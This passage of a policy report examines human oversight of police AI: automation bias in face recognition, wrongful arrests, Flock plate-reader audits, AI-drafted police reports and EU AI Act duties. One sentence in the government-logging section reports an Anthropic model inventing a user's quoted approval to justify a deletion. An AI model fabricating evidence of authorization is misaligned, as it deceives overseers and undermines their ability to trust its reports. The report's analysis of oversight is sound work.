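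Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc from about the same time had different results. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they used the advice selectively, in line with their prejudices, and tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

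Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found a similar pattern among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to choose one of two positions from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had learned from interviews with police which choice officers would find natural. For the robbery, it was the position near the highway, because cash-machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

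Officers' trust in the advice averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it fitted their professional judgment, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it didn't. Explaining the advice made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that police don't blindly trust AI but follow it when it confirms what they already think. That slightly overstates the finding, since officers' trust was above the middle of the scale even when the advice didn't fit their judgment. The scenarios also had no verified right answer, so the study can't show whether officers catch the AI's errors.

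In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

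In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed its advice an estimated 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, though some participants may have felt sure of their first answer.

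Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training helped, but they can't prove it, because the cadets also took the test three years after the public did and knew more about AI. If training is the explanation, it made the cadets better at resisting bad advice but not at accepting good advice.

Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did realistic versions of their own work, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This weakens Green's conclusion to the extent that it depends on studies of people with little reason to try.

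Working conditions also affect how well people catch an AI's mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The effect of time pressure is less certain. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which it may have increased overreliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, finds the evidence inconsistent.

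Explaining the AI's output may not help reviewers either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations combining text and images raised retired police officers' trust in a predictive policing system but did not improve their decisions.

### Why false face matches are hard to catch

The Dutch officers knew how robbers usually escape, so they could check the software's output against their own experience. An officer reviewing a face match has no such knowledge if they have never seen the suspect. The software also selects faces that resemble the photograph, so an officer who compares the two will tend to accept a wrong match.

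A high confidence score can make two faces seem more alike. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 online participants compared a surveillance image with three similar-looking candidates, each shown with a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84. On average, participants rated the similarity of the face marked 98 at 4.2 out of 7, and that of the face marked 84 at 3.2. In another task, they most often picked the candidate who had been randomly described as having committed similar crimes.

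All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74 percent of participants picked one of them in the task with scores. Many participants were probably not paying close attention, since only 21 made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. But the same paper cites earlier simulations in which even trained facial examiners made errors about 30 percent of the time, with better images than police usually have.

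*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on false matches from four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces, nine of which showed two different people. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so the test measured their skill at comparing faces without automation bias. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer at stricter settings, and the results varied by algorithm.

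On a stricter setting, the software reports a match only if the faces are more alike. This reduces false matches, but those that remain are the most convincing lookalikes, which are the hardest for a reviewer to catch. Large databases make the problem worse. If a search compares one face with *N* other people, and the software wrongly matches a fraction *f* of such pairs, it will produce about *N* × *f* false matches. At a rate of one in 100,000, a search of a million people would produce about ten.

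### Arrests after false matches

Fussey and Murray carried out the first independent review of live face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. They saw officers on the street defer to the software, tending to stop people it had matched to its watchlist even when the match was wrong. In July 2019 they described this as a "presumption to intervene", Computer Weekly reports.

Police forces sometimes publish error rates that make such mistakes look extremely rare. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009 percent of all faces scanned. But officers respond only to alerts, and almost 4 percent of those were wrong.

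Counts of wrongful arrests in the United States after a false face recognition match differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), named 14 people, some of them ACLU clients. By June the ACLU's count had reached at least 15, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because police rarely disclose that they used face recognition and most states don't require them to, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* notes.

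Ordinary evidence could have cleared many of these people. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, as Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* describes. Her case and three others show what police relied on and what they missed:

| Person and year of arrest | What police had besides the match | Evidence that pointed the other way | Time held | Source |
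|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Officers' own comparison of the photographs | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma, not Maryland | Six months | Yu and Wessler |
| Jason Killinger, 2023 | Nothing, by the officer's own account | Several IDs in his pocket | Several hours in handcuffs | Biometric Update |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | A comparison with her license photograph and social media | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee | About five months | Biometric Update |
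| Jalil Richardson, 2026 | A photo lineup shown to the witness and his brother | Time cards showing him at work, and a home 400 miles away | 86 days | Reason |

Blueprint for Free Speech reports that The Washington Post examined eight cases and found that police had failed to take basic steps, such as checking an alibi or using DNA and fingerprints they already had.

Richardson's lineup depended on the software's match, so it was not an independent check. The software had picked someone who resembled the culprit. Police normally fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble that candidate, not the culprit, so the candidate is likely to look most like the person the witness saw. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind.

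Written policies did not prevent these arrests. In 2025 the sheriff of Jacksonville, Florida, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as grounds for arrest. The sheriff's office then pursued Richardson. It denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the magazine *Reason* could identify only one other investigative technique, the lineup. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police for treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads.

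These cases can't show how often review fails, because when a reviewer rejects a false match, no arrest follows and the public never hears about it. They also can't show what would have happened without the software, since detectives also arrest innocent people when a witness is mistaken. Experiments can isolate the software's influence by assigning advice at random, but participants know that nobody will go to jail over a wrong answer, and they rarely face pressure from a superior to make an arrest.

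### Designs that could improve review

Even an unreliable reviewer can be better than none. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers caught false matches that commercial algorithms had accepted, and most of the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice they could check. In the arrests above, police could also have found the errors from Killinger's IDs and Richardson's time cards, without any special skill at comparing faces.

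That favors requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the face-recognition match. Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the department no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law, according to Yu and Wessler.

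Detroit police's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor. The drop reduces the chances of a false match, but it doesn't show that officers review each match better.

A court has given other departments a reason to look for independent evidence. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in the city of Florence had arrested for check fraud in 2024. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). For now, he also denied the detective the immunity that often protects officers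 from such lawsuits. Osorio says the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads. He isn't on the ACLU's April list, so his case may add to the count. Personal liability might work better than policy has, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which making people answer for their decisions reduced automation bias.

Another option is to hide the software's scores and shuffle its list of candidates. Some fingerprint examiners advocate this because, in an earlier experiment, examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared first and more often called it a match, even though the order was random. Hiding the scores would remove one source of bias, but reviewers would still have to compare candidates that look alike.

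A second reviewer helps only if that person judges independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of false matches. Two independent reviewers would together miss 9 percent, but if the second always endorses the first one's decision, they would still miss 30 percent. The real figure would probably fall between the two, because a convincing lookalike is hard for both reviewers to spot. The effectiveness of the European Union's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches therefore depends on what the second person sees before deciding.

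### When AI may have written the reviewer's reasons

A case in England raises doubts about whether a record of human review proves that the review took place. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), a police watchdog, is investigating a Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations (IOPC, 2026). Derbyshire Constabulary had authorized Microsoft's Copilot in May 2025 to help officers draft reports and summarize information, on condition that they did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the detective to the IOPC in June 2026 after an internal review, and the IOPC began investigating in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over 'inappropriate' use of AI* (2026).

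HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία* ("Britain") relays a Financial Times report that the detective allegedly used AI for "decision logs", in which detectives record their reasons for each stage of an investigation and which defense lawyers can examine. If the allegation is true, one safeguard, the detective's own judgment, may have been missing. A supervisor or lawyer who read the log would find a reason for every decision but couldn't tell whether a person had thought it through. The IOPC is examining about 13 months of Copilot use, and its announcement does not state whether any supervisor checked the detective's decisions in that period.

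## Audit logs and technical limits, and how much misuse they catch

A detective writes his own decision log, so its accuracy depends on his honesty. A plate reader's audit log is harder to falsify because software writes most of it. When someone runs a Flock search, the system records the account, the time and the plate. The officer enters the offense type, any typed reason and any case number.

### How a log can reveal tampering

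Flock Safety says in *What Happens if Law Enforcement Misuses the Flock System* that audit records "cannot simply be erased". A standard method lets outsiders check such a promise. Software calculates a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if the entry changes. Each hash also depends on the one before it, which links the entries in a chain.

The invented log below calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number that stands for the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. Entry 2 gives 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so its fingerprint is 29.

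| Entry | Officer, plate and typed reason | Entry as a number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams, plate A, "stolen vehicle" | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Baker, plate B, "drugs" | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | Adams, plate C, "missing person" | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| 4 | Clark, plate D, "robbery" | 58 | 96 | 45 |

Suppose plate B belongs to Baker's ex-wife, and he later replaces it in the log with another plate, which changes the entry's number from 45 to 46. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 45 at the end instead of 96. If he deleted the entry, the auditor would get 63. With two-digit codes, a forger could by chance find a false entry that leaves the final number unchanged, but real fingerprints are so long that this is practically impossible.

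An administrator who controls the database could still recalculate all the later fingerprints and save the new ones. To prevent this, someone outside the agency has to keep a copy of the last fingerprint, but they don't need to see the searches.

The chain can prove that Baker typed "drugs", but not that he was lying. FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that an officer in Haines City, Florida, accused of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times, allegedly entered reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics". False reasons seem to be a much bigger problem than altered records. Only one of the 279 entries in the Institute for Justice's database mentions tampering, by a former officer in West Chester, Ohio, who received five years of probation.

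### Vague reasons

Many officers wouldn't need to lie, because their departments accept almost any reason for a search. The Institute found that in Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

The Institute for Justice represents two drivers who are suing Norfolk. Its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) states that the city admitted its police did not begin looking at the reasons until May 2025, and dismisses the audits since then as box-checking, given the number of searches.

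But a vague reason for a search is poor evidence of misuse. On July 1, 2025, a driver who had run out of fuel in Norfolk called 911, then sped off when police arrived and hit an officer. Police searched for the car's plate nearly 900 times. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) found that police gave reasons including "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "suspicious" and "123". An auditor looking for repeated searches with poor explanations would have flagged these legitimate searches.

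A Virginia law that took effect that same day requires officers to state a purpose. WHRO analyzed 200,000 searches by nearly 150 agencies from the law's first months and still found many entries such as "T" and "inv". One deputy in Northampton County had run over 500 searches on more than 100 plates, citing suspicious activity or a suspicious vehicle. His sheriff agreed that the wording was too general but said the searches were part of drug investigations. The sheriff's office audits its searches every month and has never referred a deputy to internal affairs over them. The lack of referrals could mean that nobody misused the system or that the auditors couldn't detect misuse.

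### How misuse came to light

The Institute's database has 215 entries on personal or unspecified misuse, and 36 of them indicate how it surfaced. Other reporting supplies the answer for 18 more:

| How the misuse surfaced | Institute's entries | Added from other reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 16 | 14 (Savannah, Albany and Bibb County, Georgia) | 30 |
| Reporters' questions or records requests | 10 | 1 (Lufkin, Texas) | 11 |
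| A victim's complaint | 4 | 2 (Braselton, Georgia, and Katy, Texas) | 6 |
| The website Have I Been Flocked | 3 | 1 (Joplin, Missouri) | 4 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Of the Institute's 36 entries, half came from people outside the police, including one public complaint listed under "other". The additional cases shift the balance toward audits, but all 14 of the added audit cases come from only three agencies. Nobody knows how the other 161 cases surfaced, and the table can't include undetected misuse.

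Audits seem to have been catching more misuse recently. Of the Institute's 16 audit cases, 14 are dated after April 2026, when Flock released its audit tool. The tool probably helped, as did press coverage that gave police chiefs a reason to look.

Some departments, such as Katy's, did little auditing before then. Prosecutors allege that a Katy officer tracked his ex-wife from November 2024 to April 2025, and he has pleaded not guilty. Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits* reports that the department had no record of auditing his searches before she complained in October 2025. A policy file dated September 2025 required monthly random audits and a quarterly audit of every user, but it is unclear when the department began them.

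### What Have I Been Flocked added

Have I Been Flocked can cover searches by many agencies with logs from only a few. Its *Virginia Data Drop* describes 12.7 million searches from the logs of two agencies, a sheriff's office in a county of 32,700 people and the police department of a town of 6,600. The logs are so large because they include searches by outside police that covered the two agencies' cameras.

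Hurd (2026) reports in *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People* that local activists in Joplin used the site to find 542 searches labeled "test" that tracked an officer's wife's car and a second vehicle over ten months. The police department investigated after the group reported the searches, and the officer no longer works there.

The site also calculates warning signs for each user. Van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* reports that Michael Steffman, the Braselton police chief, had run 2,707 searches on only 42 plates, including 411 searches on a single plate, and had given four different reasons. Another warning sign is a score from 0 to 3.18 that measures how widely a user's searches are spread over the day. The maximum is the natural logarithm of 24, so the score appears to use the standard entropy formula, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of searches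 in each hour. Searches spread evenly over an eight-hour shift would score 2.08. Steffman scored 2.71, equivalent to an even spread over 15 hours.

Van Pelt warns that such patterns are easier to recognize after an arrest. On the same site, another Braselton officer's searches looked more suspicious than Steffman's. The numbers justify asking an officer for an explanation, but they don't prove stalking.

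This outside check may be getting weaker now that Flock has removed names and plates from camera owners' logs, as van Pelt notes. A woman looking for her own plate would need the log of the agency that searched for it, which may be the department where her ex works. Agencies can also withhold plates or take a long time to respond. The logs that WHRO (2025) obtained for a story on immigration searches had no plate numbers. FOX 32 Chicago needed months of requests to get the Chicago police's logs, which showed more than 23,000 searches in three months (*Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract*, 2026).

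### Flock's audit tool

Flock first offered its Audit Assistance tool as a free option. The tool looks for searches that are unusual for an agency and shows them to the agency's administrators or commanders, according to Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that suspicious patterns include repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. Another is an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious.

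If many officers in an agency search for personal reasons, such searches may look typical when each officer is compared with the rest of the agency. Alerts to commanders would also have been of little use in Braselton, where the chief was the suspect.

By August, more than a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on, according to Langley's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). Langley announced that all police customers would have to adopt it by the end of the year, and Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) gives the deadline as January 1. Flock will also lock out users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator reviews it. Katy's police had already switched on both features in June.

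Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (2026) credits the tool with exposing misuse that led to firings and arrests. The firings in Savannah and Albany support this, and Bibb County's sheriff also credited the tool with exposing misuse by his deputies. But the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) points out that nobody has independently evaluated it. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, outsiders can't tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent.

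An evaluator could measure how much misuse the tool catches by closely investigating a random sample of users, flagged or not, and checking which of the abusers the tool had flagged. The evaluator could also plant fake stalking searches and count how many the tool flags.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 140 of Flock's 140,000 monthly users are abusers, and that the detector flags 80 percent of abusers and 1 percent of innocent users.

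- It flags 112 of the 140 abusers and misses 28.
- It also flags about 1,400 of the 139,860 innocent users.
- Of roughly 1,510 flags in total, only 112, or about 7 percent, are right.

A stricter setting would improve that share but miss more abusers. If it flagged 0.1 percent of innocent users and 50 percent of abusers, there would be 70 true flags and about 140 false ones. A third of the flags would be right, but it would miss 70 abusers instead of 28.

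Flags can be worth checking even if only 7 percent are correct, because a supervisor can clear many of them by asking for the case file. 1,510 flags spread over Flock's 5,000 or more police customers would average less than one per agency. The greater danger is that supervisors who see 12 or 13 false flags for every true one will start dismissing them without checking. False flags do more harm when they trigger automatic lockouts, since each one could stop a detective's work until an administrator responds.

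### Limits that act before a search

An audit finds misuse after an officer has seen where someone's car was. Other limits can block the search or reduce what it reveals. The evidence for these limits comes mostly from individual agencies' experience, not from comparisons of misuse with and without them.

Flock has offered its case-number requirement as an option since July 2025 and will soon impose it on all police customers. Langley calls the early results "promising" but gives no figures. He used to resist such rules, but *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him telling the BBC that groups demanding an active case number were right: "I think it should be required." Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told the Post that the requirement would make lying harder and detection easier in a department "well-managed enough to care".

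An officer could still enter the number of someone else's case, so a supervisor or the software has to compare the search with the case file. Requiring a case number also slows down police responding to a crime that doesn't have one yet. An emergency bypass should help, and Flock will flag each use for review.

In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell says that a search containing a blocked keyword returns no data from those agencies' cameras. The ACLU says officers got around an earlier version of this filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock's new filters let a city accept searches about stolen cars, for example, while blocking those about immigration. Officers must also choose an offense type from a menu, which prevents nonsense answers, but they can still choose a false one.

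Giving fewer people logins reduces the number of potential abusers. At least ten of the Institute's entries involve civilian staff, including dispatchers and a secretary, some of whom may not have needed a login. Henrico County, Virginia, took access away from its fire marshals after a review found that state law did not allow it. But most of the accused are officers who could plausibly need the system, and people without access can ask a colleague to search for them. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no login.

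Authorities in Oakland County, Michigan, are investigating a former deputy who allegedly used Flock after leaving the sheriff's office. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. An agency could prevent this by linking its Flock accounts to its personnel records, so that access ends promptly when an officer leaves the agency or is taken off duty. This would hardly hinder investigators, but it would not stop abuse by officers who are still on duty.

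Police could require a second officer to approve each search before the system shows any results. Norfolk's 230,000 searches in two years average about 315 a day, so one-minute approvals would take the department more than five hours a day. Requiring approval only for repeated searches of the same plate would take less time and target stalking, but police would need an exception for cases like the Norfolk chase.

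Requiring a second person's approval also fails if that person is loyal to the one asking. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and his deputy resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's ex-wife.

The Institute for Justice goes further and wants police to get a warrant from a judge, who would be independent of the department. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, told the Post that license-plate searches are usually urgent and that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to a threat. Police could use an emergency exception for urgent searches, but someone would have to check that they did not overuse it.

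**Short retention.** Langley reports that when police search without a full plate number, they do so within a week of the data's collection more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that Flock's new seven-day default would rarely hinder those searches. The ACLU quotes Flock as giving roughly the same figure for all searches. That claim is broader because it includes searches for a full plate, where a detective may be more interested in the car's older movements. In the Norfolk chase, most searches covered the previous 30 days.

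Flock's "Evidence Mode" will let detectives save data for longer as evidence. The ACLU recommends keeping data for only 48 hours. It warns that the feature could become a loophole if it preserves everything a search returns, including the movements of people nobody suspects.

A seven-day retention limit prevents an officer from reconstructing months of someone's past in one search. It does much less to stop a stalker who checks every day, since he can write down each location before the system deletes it. Steffman sometimes searched dozens of times a week. Deletion can also fail, as in Bangor, Maine, where another company's cameras kept data beyond the state's 21-day limit and its technicians could not fix them.

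**Geographic limits.** WHRO (2025) found that a user in Fairfax County, Virginia, searched data from more than 76,000 cameras on March 11, 2025. Restricting searches to nearby cameras would make it harder to follow someone who had moved away, but an officer could still track an ex who lived in the same town. The restriction would also hurt legitimate investigations that cross city limits. Norfolk's police chose Flock partly because neighboring cities already used it, and the driver in the July chase was caught in neighboring Portsmouth.

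These settings can also fail without anyone noticing. Virginia agencies apparently shared data with 800 out-of-state agencies after the new law restricted such sharing. The head of the state's police chiefs' association said some departments were unsure whether Flock had turned off the sharing for them.

### The missing drafts of AI-written reports

Plate-reader logs preserve what an officer asked the software to do, but Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, keeps less of what the AI did. An Axon executive quoted in Boing Boing's *Axon's AI police report generator designed to help cops avoid "disclosure headaches"* (2025) said the company does not store the original draft, "by design". Axon's own records system keeps the edited report if the officer submits it there, but if the officer pastes the text into another company's system and closes the browser tab, Axon keeps nothing.

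The executive's reason was that storing drafts would "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A defense lawyer could ask for a stored draft and compare it with the final report. EFF concluded in July 2025 that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher could meaningfully audit how officers use Draft One.

The issue reached Australia in October 2026, when *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail* (Sainsbury, 2026) reported that law enforcement agencies had spent $400 million on Axon's tasers, cameras and cloud storage. The same month, Australia's ABC News reported on a test of Draft One using a past case. The software wrote that someone with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts that she had said in the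 body-camera footage that there were no threats. The officer reviewing the draft caught the mistake. If he had missed it, a lawyer could still have found it by checking the video. But without the original draft, nobody could have proved whether the AI or the officer had added the threat.

At least one American court has trusted a report less because this information was missing. In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, reviewed an arrest report that disclosed the use of Draft One. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that he found probable cause for the misdemeanor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. In a drunk-driving case involving a different AI product, he released the suspect.

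Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, advises agencies to be ready to prove how they created a report, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*. An agency could largely do this by saving the AI's draft, the officer's edits and the final version, each with a chained fingerprint. These records would show who changed what, but not how carefully the officer read the parts left unchanged.

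### Logging all government AI

Forethought wants governments to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and proposes that the United States designate these logs as federal records. It also wants software to automatically report suspicious AI behavior to outside overseers, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that reviews secret intelligence surveillance. Such outside alerts would suit cases like Steffman's.

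Forethought argues that AI agents are in principle easier to audit than officials, because as they work they produce written reasoning and records that other AI systems can examine. But an agent's reasoning can be misleading, as when an Anthropic model invented a quotation as evidence that a user had approved a deletion. An overseer would also need an independent record of the orders the agent received and the actions it took.

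One objection is that police don't want suspects to learn that officers are searching for them, which is partly why Flock removed details from camera owners' logs. Much military and intelligence work is also classified. Designating logs as federal records would not necessarily make them public, since agencies can withhold sensitive records. Police could also publish their logs after a delay, or give an outside inspector the full log and the public only the fingerprints. The public could then detect later tampering but would depend on the inspector to notice misuse.

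The other objection is the workload. The Institute for Justice (2026), responding to Flock's August changes, argued that audits can't work when too few people are assigned to them, as it says happened in Norfolk. Logging every government use of AI would produce far more records than those audits cover. If AI agents performed a million tasks a day and the monitoring software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, overseers would receive 1,000 false alerts a day. They could use AI to sort the alerts, but would then have to check that the sorting was reliable. Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and favors those that add protection without giving up much capability.

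## Laws and inspections, and what inspectors have found

An audit log helps outsiders only if someone can make the police keep it and hand it over. The European Union (EU) has one AI law for all its member states, but many of the duties the law places on police do not apply yet. The United States has no equivalent. The rules on what officers there may do with a product vary by state, and federal agents work under a White House memo that their own agencies can partly waive.

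### Live face recognition in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines the two texts. Article 5 forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. In practice this mainly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police can't get around the ban by waiting a few moments before making the comparison.

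Police can still scan faces in public when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

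Under the EU AI Act, detectives can scan faces at a railway station for a murder suspect only if their country has passed a law allowing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that member states can choose whether to adopt the exceptions to the ban, and that the ban is complete in any country that does nothing. The police force must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must limit the time, the place and the people sought.

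In an emergency, the force may start scanning without permission but must ask a judge for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the force must stop at once and delete the results. It must also notify two regulators of each use, and it can't arrest someone solely because the software found a match.

A police chief can't grant this permission, so the rule is a check on unlawful command. But it covers only a small part of police AI. License plates are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover a plate-reader network like Flock's. It also doesn't cover systems that a government uses exclusively for national security. A government might try to relabel a public-order operation as national security, though the word "exclusively" would make that harder if the police also used the system for ordinary crime.

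Article 5 also bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, and face databases built by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

### The duties for other high-risk systems

The Act classes many other police systems as high-risk, so police may use them if they meet certain duties. For example, police who search stored images for a known suspect need authorization from a court or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect if they have objective facts linked to the crime.

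Several of the wrongful arrests in the United States began with the kind of search this exemption covers, which a European force could run without asking a judge. The suspect's protection would be the rule that police can't act on a match alone, and a force might claim to have followed that rule by comparing a few photographs.

At least two trained people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. But a member state can drop this requirement for law enforcement if it considers two checks disproportionate.

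Before first using a high-risk system, a police force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the force will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. In similar cases, the force can rely on an assessment by the supplier. The force then sends the results to a regulator.

Police must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and national law can require a longer period. Michael Steffman's searches in Braselton went on for about 13 months, so a force that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earlier half of such a record.

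Police register their high-risk systems in a section of an EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. This keeps criminals from learning what the police use, but it also keeps journalists and defense lawyers from finding out.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months. EU legislators said this was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

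| Rule for police | Does it apply now? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live face recognition, with exceptions | Yes | February 2, 2025 |
| Confirmation of matches by two people | No | December 2, 2027 |
| Authorization to search stored images for a known suspect | No | December 2, 2027 |
| General duty to assess the impact on rights | No | December 2, 2027 |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | No | December 2, 2027 |
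| Registration in the non-public database | On paper, yes | August 2, 2026 |

Legislators postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, so it is unclear how much a police force has to register today. The general duty to carry out impact assessments starts in 2027, but Article 5 already makes an assessment a condition of live face recognition, so a force that uses one of the exceptions seems to need one now.

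If a supplier sold the first unit of a model before December 2027, the duties generally apply to that model only after a significant change in its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A police force could therefore buy an old model in 2028 and use it for two years before the model had to comply.

*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. But in the regulation, that date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, which suggests that police using a new system must comply from December 2027.

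### What the Court of Appeal found wrong in South Wales

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police. The leading British decision is *Bridges*, a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its vans scanned faces in Cardiff crowds while he was shopping in 2017 and while he was at a protest in 2018. The software deleted the face data of people who didn't match the force's watchlist.

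The court found these faults:

- The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data-protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, as its equality duty required.

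The court did not find the scanning disproportionate, so South Wales Police was free to write narrower rules and resume scanning, which it did. *Bridges* shows that a court can require a police force to limit its officers' discretion while leaving the force to write those limits.

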